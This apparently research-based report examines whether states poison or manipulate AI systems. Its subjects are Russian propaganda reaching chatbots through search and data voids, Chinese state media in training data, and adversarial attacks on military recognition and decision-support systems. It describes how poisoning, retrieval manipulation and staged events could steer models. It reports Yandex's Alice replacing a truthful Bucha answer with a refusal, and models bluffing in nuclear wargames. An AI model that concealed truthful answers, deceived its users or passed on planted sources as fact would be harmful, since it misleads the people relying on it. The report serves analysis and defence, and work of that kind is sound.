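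The test has limits, some of which the researchers point out. They used only three broad questions, all in English, and didn't measure how much reliable material existed on each topic. They also can't rule out that the chatbots hallucinated, or made up, some of the false answers. They consider this unlikely, because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none invented web addresses. But data voids can't easily explain Gemini's false answers, which had no visible connection to Pravda.

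The two explanations also conflict less than the study's title suggests. A data void explains why a search finds a page, while grooming is a claim about why someone published it. A propagandist who invents a battle in an obscure village creates a void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that Pravda works this way. They reason that an operator who wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda's sites copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind, including stories that Western media cover heavily.

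That argument counts against a carefully targeted operation, but a network that copies everything will still fill some voids by accident. A user who asks about Volnoye gets an equally wrong answer whether or not anyone planned it.

### What voters in Latvia would have seen

The NATO centre announced its findings twice, with opposite conclusions. In September 2026 its director, Jānis Sārts, told the Latvian magazine *Ir* about a test with more than 50 election questions. bb.lv's news report on the interview, *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026; roughly, "Asked in Russian about Latvia's elections, AI relies more on…"), states that Russian propaganda influenced about 40% of the answers in Russian and hardly any in Latvian. Sārts concluded that someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately in connection with the election. In support, he said that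 the same test in another country had produced no such results.

The full study, published in November, doesn't bear this out. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, close to the earlier figure. But three other findings count against a campaign aimed at the election:

- The rate did not rise as the election approached.
- The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile citations, or 44 of 4,531 by Defence24's account. Most of the rest went to sources that don't hide their connection to the Russian state, such as the foreign ministry and the broadcaster Sputnik.
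- The researchers saw a similar pattern in Sweden's 2026 election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. The rate was at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali.

In Sweden, where Arabic and Somali are also minority languages, the problem is specific to Russian, so it can't be explained by chatbots handling minority languages badly in general. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the assistants select sources. They think the effect was stronger in Latvia than in Sweden because Latvia's Russian-language media has long been a target of Russian influence.

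A steady rate is consistent with a deliberate effort that began years earlier and never changed pace. In a sense, Russia has made such an effort by spending decades building media outlets for Russian speakers abroad. But it built these outlets to reach people, and most of the outlets existed before chatbots did.

The study also contradicts part of the data-void explanation. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, in 54.3% of answers about history, language and national minorities and 52.9% of answers about the parties' positions. The assistants evidently found reliable material on these topics when the question was in Latvian, so a shortage of facts about Latvian politics can't explain why they cited hostile-state sources nearly nine times as often in Russian.

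A likelier reason is that the assistants search mostly in the language of the question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which multilingual search systems favoured documents in the user's language or in widely used languages. Someone who asks in Russian then gets Russian-language pages, and on politics many of those reflect the Kremlin's position. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the law suppresses other views on certain subjects, so a single viewpoint dominates even on topics with thousands of pages.

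Data voids therefore explain why a chatbot would link to Pravda in English, and the dominance of state sources in one language explains the answers in Latvia. ISD's results are consistent with this. ISD tested five languages, none of them Russian, and found that the language made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources. Only two of the links in the study came from Pravda.

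Citing a state source is often harmless. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the answers as generally factual, and they didn't show that any voter changed their mind. The assistants' more definite fault was that they seldom told readers where the information came from. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 (5%) named the outlet in the main text.

A chatbot's answers sometimes depend less on its sources than on the company that runs it. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* describes a test of Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case it generated a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. The model could evidently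 produce a truthful answer, so the refusal must have come from a rule or filter that somebody added.

### Retrieval or training?

None of these audits isolates an effect of training. They mostly tested chatbots that search the web, and the chatbots almost certainly found recent claims, such as the one about Volnoye, by searching. The audits show retrieval of state sources and at most retrieval manipulation, not data poisoning.

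Li and colleagues tested whether retrieved state media can change a model's answers. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, and asked each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. They gave four models state media articles to read before answering. When the models read only one claimant's media, their answers moved towards that country's claim. English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Giving a model articles from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages, but also made them agree less often with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of fact.

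This is good causal evidence, because the researchers controlled what each model read. But the models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and Li and colleagues leave testing newer systems to later work. A real search would also usually return a mix of state media and other pages.

The best evidence that state propaganda affects chatbots through their training data concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this material from training data to finished models. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages matching about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 more articles from an official propaganda app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the dataset's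 Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share with matches was as high as 24%.

They next tested whether commercial models had learned this material. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave a model the first ten words of each and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, and they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text no more often. This suggests the models saw the material in training, since a model is unlikely to guess ten particular words by chance.

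To measure how scripted articles affect a model's answers, researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and a random sample of Chinese web text both had weaker effects. This suggests that the scripts themselves have an effect beyond that of the general tone of writing in Chinese.

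The conditions made an effect more likely. The model had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the researchers added the articles after its main training, so little other text offset their influence. The researchers also compared answers in pairs, which shows which answer is friendlier but not how much friendlier it is or whether either answer is false.

The remaining studies look for the same pattern in commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated so that the raters couldn't tell which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases, but found no difference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models answering in that language were more favourable to the government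 where the press was less free. Messing, one of the co-authors, has since repeated several of the tests on newer models. He reports that the pattern holds and that the newer models complete far more of the state-media phrases.

Waight and colleagues don't claim that any one of the six studies is decisive. Chinese and English answers could differ for other reasons, such as a model adapting its answers to the reader's presumed views. But together the studies make a strong case that state media influence models through training. Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", which makes it an inherited bias. They also warn that their result gives states a reason to try to influence models deliberately.

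State media's share of the training data may grow without any such attempt. Li and colleagues found that state media of all kinds, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in English web crawls. Within that group, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and much of the recent increase came from independent broadcasters starting to block crawlers. The researchers have counted the US-funded Voice of America as government-controlled since 2025, so the category is not limited to hostile states. With their 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media can make up a much larger part of the data in smaller languages, such as 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones.

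An audit could test whether the Pravda network has had an effect through training. Researchers would need two sets of false claims: some that Pravda published first, on a known date, and similar ones that they had made up and nobody had published. They would put both sets to two models with the search function off. One model's training data would end before Pravda published the claims, and the other's would end afterwards. The effect would be

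(published − invented, in the later model) − (published − invented, in the earlier model)

where each term is the share of claims that the model endorses. If the later model endorsed 12% of the published claims and 7% of the invented ones, and the earlier model endorsed 8% and 7%, the effect would be 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. The invented claims are there because some models agree with almost any suggestion in a question. Without them, a gullible model would look like a poisoned one. Even a clear result would show only that the claims had entered the training data, perhaps through other sites that copied them, and it would leave open whether anyone had intended that.

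### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project has tried to calculate how many people in the European Union see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* arrives at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. It describes this as a conservative minimum. The calculation has four steps:

1. The group took the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, from a 2025 survey, and multiplied it by the population. It treated the result as the number of news-related visits a month.
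2. It used Google Trends, which shows how popular search terms are relative to each other, to estimate what share of those visits concerned Ukraine.
3. It multiplied by the average number of questions that users ask per visit to a chatbot.
4. It multiplied by 18%, ISD's figure for answers that cite Russian state-attributed sources.

The first step assumes that everyone who uses chatbots for news does so once a month. Many surely do so more often, so this assumption lowers the estimate, as the group points out. If everyone did so once a week, the total would be more than four times as high.

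The second step could raise or lower it. The group illustrates its method with two search terms, "FIFA World Cup" with a popularity of 100 and "Trump" with 50, which gives Trump a share of 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. But that share depends on which terms are compared. Adding a third term with a popularity of 100 would reduce it to 50 ÷ 250, or 20%, even if people searched for Trump just as often. Google searches may also be a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot.

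The clearest fault is in the last step, which uses ISD's 18% even though that figure includes answers to biased and malicious questions. Dividing the estimate of 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. Applying the 11% that ISD found for neutral questions lowers the estimate to about 308,000.

"Russian-influenced" also means only that an answer cited a Russian state-attributed source, so an answer that quotes the foreign ministry and then refutes it would count. And the estimate provides very little evidence about grooming, although the group presents it as a measure of "groomed outputs". ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers. At that rate, about 19,000 of the 2.8 million answers would contain one.

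The group cites ISD among the organisations that have documented LLM grooming, but ISD wrote that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale. The figure of 500,000 is best read as a rough guess at how often Europeans see a Russian state source in a chatbot's answer about Ukraine, and it could be several times too high or too low.

### Do exclusion lists help?

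If the propaganda comes from web search, the developer can block certain sites. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for one with it.

The answers themselves didn't clearly improve. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, and GDI notes that these numbers are too small to show a difference. The list could have helped or had no effect. Reliably detecting a fall in agreement from 30% to 20% would require roughly 300 answers with the list and 300 without it.

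Blocking state media sites may change a chatbot's answers less than it changes its sources, because a claim that starts on a blocked site can reach the chatbot through another one. ISD saw ChatGPT answer questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an RT article about Ukrainian war crimes that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents containing text from Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. Operators of blocked sites can also register new web addresses faster than anyone can add them to a blocklist.

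In Latvia a blocklist would face a different problem, because the most frequently cited sources were well known. Blocking the Russian foreign ministry's site is easy, but a chatbot that can't consult it will be worse at explaining Russia's position, which a voter may reasonably want to know. Somebody also has to decide which sites belong on the list. A report by the British think tank Demos recommends such lists, according to *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin. The post calls the proposal state censorship and the report's claims about Russian disinformation unproven. Sites under EU sanctions are the easiest cases, since a court can review the decision to sanction them.

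Some developers apply the same idea to training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their web text before training. They cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted access to sites linked to Russian state-controlled media. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because blocking state outlets alone would leave in all the other pages that follow the official line. Filtering by topic removes more propaganda than a list of sites can, but it probably also removes some of what independent Russian writers say about the same topics.

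ISD proposes labeling state outlets instead of blocking them, so that users can see who owns an outlet when a chatbot cites it. Labels wouldn't correct a false answer, but they would address the most common fault found in the Latvian study without hiding anything from users.

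## Could adversaries mislead military and intelligence AI?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI to find targets, combine reports and write assessments. An opponent could mislead these systems by changing what a sensor detects, falsifying the data that a decision-support system combines, or staging events to exploit known tendencies in a model's judgements. Most deception in war is meant for people, so the target in any reported case may not have been an AI system.

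### How a changed surface can fool a program

An image-recognition program turns a picture into numbers and calculates a score for each kind of object it knows. In the simplest program of this kind, the score is a weighted sum:

score for "aircraft" = (weight 1 × pixel 1) + (weight 2 × pixel 2) + …

The program learns the weights in training. Someone who knows them can darken the pixels that raise the score and brighten those that lower it. If a picture has 100,000 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1 and a typical weight of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10 points. A person wouldn't notice a change that small. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03 points. Modern neural networks are far more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can still calculate how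 each pixel affects the result.

An attacker in a war can only paint, cover or move the object being photographed, whereas a researcher in a laboratory can edit the image file directly. The altered surface has to fool the model from different angles and distances and in changing light. Fine detail also disappears at long range. In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, a patch three metres across covers only 10 × 10 pixels. The attacker also usually doesn't know which model the enemy uses, let alone its weights.

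The researchers Zuxuan Wu and Tom Goldstein created a sweater with a colourful pattern that makes object-recognition programs miss the person wearing it. But according to Dakota Digital Academy, it works only in a controlled setting and is generally ineffective against real-world surveillance.

### RAND's assessment and later work

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the think tank RAND produced the best-known assessment of such attacks under military conditions. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI systems and found many infeasible to design and deploy, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Older ways of hiding objects, which don't depend on how the AI works, can be cheaper and more practical.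 They concluded that academic research had exaggerated the risk.

Their study was about hiding things from a system, so it is weaker evidence about attempts to make a system detect something that isn't there. It is also nearly four years old, and militaries now use AI for many more tasks.

Newer work reaches a similar conclusion. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that the attacks in academic papers often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the field. An attacker with access to the network will often find it easier to hack the AI system and delete an aircraft from its output than to disguise the aircraft. A study for the US Air Force, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most,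 attacks of this kind.

These are expert judgements rather than measurements from combat. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SABER to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Its results should provide better evidence if any become public.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching missile seekers. The War Zone reported the confirmation in 2024 in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

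SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* quotes Moore calling the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of how small changes can cause trouble for image recognition. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remarks are informed testimony about what the tactic can do, but she didn't cite Russian orders or describe a missile that had missed. Business Insider reported more cautiously that the tyres can confuse such weapons, and noted that other observers thought they were shields. Russia has not explained why it uses them.

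Some of the technology that the tyres might defeat is older than modern AI. Some cruise missiles carry a stored picture of the target and compare it with the view from their camera on the final approach. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres could prevent a match by breaking up an aircraft's infrared outline. Russia had already painted large parts of its Black Sea warships black at around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles, which home in on targets in this way. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* says the paint very likely had the same purpose.

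If the tyres were a disguise, they were meant to fool machines, since people could easily recognise the bombers in satellite images. There is no public measurement of whether the tyres worked. Ukrainian drones hit several bombers in June 2025, including some with tyres on them, but remote pilots steered those drones by video, with AI as a backup. The raid therefore provides very little evidence about whether tyres stop an image-matching missile.

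The tyres were probably a state's attempt to evade automated recognition. Showing that they worked against a deployed system would require evidence that a weapon missed because of them.

### Decoys and false positions

There is better evidence that traditional decoys work. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials said that Russian drones had spotted the copies and relayed their positions, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. The officials had a reason to boast, and the article doesn't mention a recognition program. Still, the report is good evidence that a cheap object can fool a drone crew and the people planning the strike. A program trained on pictures of real launchers might well make the same mistake, because the copies are meant to look like real launchers.

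An attacker can also falsify position data instead of altering a physical object. Ships broadcast their identity and location through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions and has no reliable way to check that a message is genuine. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who analyzes ship-tracking data, found false tracks for nearly a hundred warships from the previous year or so, but nobody has publicly proved who made them.

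Anyone who relies on ship-tracking data could have been the target, including journalists, naval officers and software. False tracks now matter more for AI because companies use it to process this data in bulk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes MizarVision, a Chinese firm that publishes the positions of US forces. The firm analyses satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, and claims to have found the equipment the United States was moving to the Middle East before the war with Iran. If US forces broadcast false positions, they could mislead both the firm's system and its customers. Comparing the signals with satellite images would expose some false tracks, as the webcams did in Odesa.

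| Case | What was changed | Whom or what it could fool | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | The aircraft's outline | Mainly image-matching weapons | A US official's general remark |
| Dark paint on warships | The ship's infrared outline | Mainly image-matching missiles | None public |
| Wooden rocket launchers | The objects on the ground | Drone crews and planners, possibly software | Ukrainian officials' account of wasted missiles |
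| False warship tracks | Public position data | People and software | False tracks appeared in public data |

States have tried to deceive sensors and data feeds in the field, but investigators have not publicly traced a military mistake to an AI system that an opponent had fooled.

### More sources, more ways in

A decision-support system combines information from many sources and suggests what deserves attention. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to the Brennan Center, Maven searches data from satellites, drones, other military sensors, commercial data brokers and social media. It also includes Anthropic's model Claude. A speaker at the Carnegie Endowment said that every US combatant command has Maven.

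The US military used Maven heavily in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each target took one person an hour to check, about 43 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all. A large military could supply that many people, but the public figures don't show how much checking took place. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions.

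An opponent who wanted to corrupt Maven's classified data would have to break into a protected network or deceive a military sensor. Social media and commercial data are much easier to reach. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that adding sources makes a military system more useful but also more exposed. The problem extends beyond the United States, as Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

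Mixing sources can also make a false report seem better supported than it is. The usual way to combine pieces of evidence is to multiply:

new odds = old odds × strength of report 1 × strength of report 2 × …

Multiplying the odds for each new report is valid only if the reports are independent. If a ship has a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying weapons parts and each report triples the odds, the chance is 0.3% after one report and about 20% after five. But if all five reports are copies of a single false story, the correct estimate is still 0.3%. Language models don't normally do this calculation explicitly, but a model or person that treats repetition as confirmation will overestimate the chance in the same way.

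Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that commanders can keep their formal authority while algorithms determine which information they see and which options look feasible. This makes corrupted data more dangerous, because the software may never show operators or commanders the report that would have contradicted it.

Military AI can end up with bad data even if no adversary tampers with it. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Three senior Democratic senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes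 that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish this. If the reports are accurate, outdated data led to the kind of error an adversary might try to cause by planting false data.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported the most serious known case of an AI error in military intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

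The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a full account of CNN's findings. The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with classified signals intelligence and open-source information. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the underlying information and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

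The reporting describes a mistake that a chatbot made and an analyst passed on. No published account attributes the error to an adversary, and nobody has suggested that China or Iran falsified the manifest, planted an article for the chatbot to find or tampered with the model. The case therefore isn't an example of data poisoning or retrieval manipulation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated responded to its questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A later account in Homeland Security Newswire says the components were supposedly on their way to Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN didn't specify where the ship was bound.

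If CNN's account is right, it is strong evidence for the assumption that people rely on AI output. People came close to using force because of a claim that a chatbot had produced and that circulated as an ordinary intelligence report. An attacker who could get a false claim to the right analyst might benefit from the same haste. But the attacker would also have to know what the analyst would ask and which sources the chatbot would use, and the claim would then have to survive the check that stopped this operation.

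That check came very late. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says there is no information on which verification procedures, if any, the military applied earlier. The US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce, according to CNN reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, does label AI-generated intelligence products with a standard notice, according to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*. Such a notice might have prompted someone to check the ship's manifest sooner, whether the false claim came from an enemy or from the chatbot.

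### Commercial models in military use

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued against this kind of use in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argue that because outsiders can't inspect or reliably trace the training data of commercial models, a military that adopts one takes on material it can't vet, including anything an adversary may have planted. They also worry that personal information in the training data could help adversaries with their own surveillance and targeting. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

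The military can't trace the training data, so it can't rule out poisoning, but this doesn't show that poisoning is likely. Experiments on poisoning through the open web show that getting access to training data is much easier than controlling a finished model's answers. A backdoor that a supplier trained into the model would be harder to dismiss, because the supplier can test it before delivery.

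Building a separate model also has drawbacks. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) lists scarce and inconsistent data among the main obstacles to using AI to anticipate geopolitical events. A model trained only on vetted military records would have less data to learn from, and those records contain errors too. A compromise is to run a commercial model on a closed network. This prevents it from looking up a propaganda site during a crisis, but does not change what it learned in training.

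The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction to the one Khlaaf and her co-authors recommend. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months. Google won a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists later arrangements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the maker of Grok. It also describes a dispute with Anthropic, which the government briefly banned after it refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons.

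Military tools also differ little from commercial ones. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

Intelligence work was an early part of this. OODA Loop's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* describes how US Marines deployed in the Pacific in 2024 used a chatbot to search intelligence for threats to their unit. CTC Sentinel (2025), a terrorism journal published at West Point, questioned the common belief that such tools would help organisations like Special Operations Command analyse large amounts of data. The analyst in the ship case worked for that command.

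Widespread use of military AI gives adversaries more to gain from attacking it, but it isn't evidence of an attack. ExecutiveGov, promoting a defence conference, states that adversaries are "actively seeking" to compromise military AI and may be targeting its data. Its examples are laboratory experiments, a hypothetical case about vehicle images, and the Pravda network's articles, none of which is an attack on a military system. The record so far shows that an adversary could plausibly corrupt the data used by decision-support systems, that people rely on those systems' output, and that serious errors have occurred with no known attacker behind them.

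### How models judge crises

An opponent could also exploit a bias that nobody planted. If a model tends to overreact to a certain kind of event, a government that knows this can stage one without tampering with the model or its training data.

Researchers have measured several tendencies of this kind. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, military intervention, international cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries involved and compared the models' recommended actions.

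Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model gave significantly more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude. All seven models treated countries differently to some extent, often recommending more restraint for Russia and China than for the United States and the UK. Staff in Washington and Beijing who described the same crisis to the same model might therefore get different advice. These models are at least two generations out of date, and newer ones may have other biases.

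For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model chose to give in, even when it was losing.

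The most useful finding for an opponent is that GPT-5.2 was comparatively restrained in games without a fixed end but much more aggressive when there was a deadline. Someone who knew that might issue an ultimatum to provoke it, or avoid one to keep it restrained.

These numbers, however, come from a small sample of 21 games among three models, and the rules offered nuclear weapons as a move. No humans played under the same rules for comparison. A model that plays a president in a game may also behave differently from one that helps an analyst summarise reports.

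An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' behavior. This suggests that an opponent could influence the models' advice by changing the situation, though the researchers didn't test deliberate manipulation.

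### From a known bias to a useful one

An opponent who wanted to profit from such a bias in a real crisis would need several more things to be true.

1. **The opponent knows the model.** Commercial models make this easier, because anyone can buy access to a similar version and rehearse. But the military version may have different instructions and additional data, and developers replace their models every few months.

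2. **The model reacts predictably.** Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues put the same crisis questions to five models repeatedly in 2024. All five gave answers that differed in substance. A bias that shows up over hundreds of trials may be of little use to a government that gets one attempt.

3. **The opponent controls enough of the input.** It can choose its own statements and troop movements. It can't easily control the satellite images, intercepted messages and allied reports that the model receives at the same time.

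4. **People follow the advice.** Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults from nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. These were members of the public, though, and trained officers might behave differently.

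5. **The result helps the opponent.** A government that provokes its enemy's AI into recommending a nuclear strike has made its own position much worse. The bias that Payne found would mostly benefit a third country that wanted the other two to fight.

The second step limits the attack even if everything else works. Suppose an ultimatum raises the chance that a model recommends escalation from 45% to 60%. The ultimatum would then change the recommendation in only about 15 crises out of 100.

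An adversary could in principle exploit state-required bias in Chinese models in the same way, if a foreign ministry relied on one of those models. So far, researchers have shown these biases only in simulations and benchmarks, and there is no public case of a state using such a bias against an opponent.

### What Chinese military writing suggests

Writings by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, provide some evidence about whether China would want to attack an opponent's AI. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), by Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND, draws on PLA textbooks that describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders and weapons. According to the textbooks, a force should try to win by disrupting the flow of information in the enemy's system, attacking the points that hold it together, and slowing its decisions.

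Feeding false data to an enemy's targeting system would fit this theory well, as would jamming a radar, cutting a cable or bombing a headquarters. The textbooks that Engstrom used were also written before militaries had language models. The theory makes attacks on military AI more plausible, but it doesn't show that the PLA prefers poisoning to its other options.

Western analysts present more recent Chinese writing on AI as largely about China's own use of the technology. Watson describes the PLA's idea of "intelligentized warfare", which includes using AI to combine data and help commanders plan. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals published in 2023 and 2024. The report covers AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. If the PLA buys such systems, it too will have to worry about false data.

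Some Chinese officers distrust generative AI. The Washington Times (2023) quotes two PLA researchers who called ChatGPT a "black-box model" and warned that nobody could guarantee it wouldn't harm its users. The quotation comes from a report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, which concluded that the PLA wouldn't use generative AI widely in combat until it could fully trust the technology.

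Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* comes closest to describing an attack on foreign intelligence. It suggests that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to make open-source information less valuable to foreign agencies. Fake documents and images would mislead human analysts as well as chatbots. This is the American company's own assessment of what China could do, and it cautions that the PLA articles, patents and procurement records it used don't necessarily reflect official PLA policy.

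## Why are there so few public cases, and what does that show?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a state poisoned a deployed model or hid a backdoor in one. A public case would probably appear in a database of attacks on AI, an official threat assessment, or AI companies' reports on misuse of their products. These sources describe plenty of hostile activity, but each would miss certain kinds of attack.

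### What the incident databases contain

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. As of July, it contained 68 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers carried out the attack, and only 18 incidents. PoisonGPT and Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains are both exercises. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", which is misleading because most of them are exercises.

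The 18 incidents can be sorted by what the attacker did:

| What the attacker did | Incidents | State named as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI as a tool against someone else | 2 | 1 |
| Stole access to models or copied them | 3 | 0 |
| Manipulated retrieval | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned data or planted a backdoor in a model | 2 | 0 |
| Tried to fool a finished system (evasion) | 5 | 0 |
| Tampered with AI software or hijacked the computers running it | 5 | 0 |
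| Found exposed code and data | 1 | 0 |

The case involving a state is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. LAMEHUG sent requests to a language model, which wrote the commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. The hackers used the model without needing to tamper with it.

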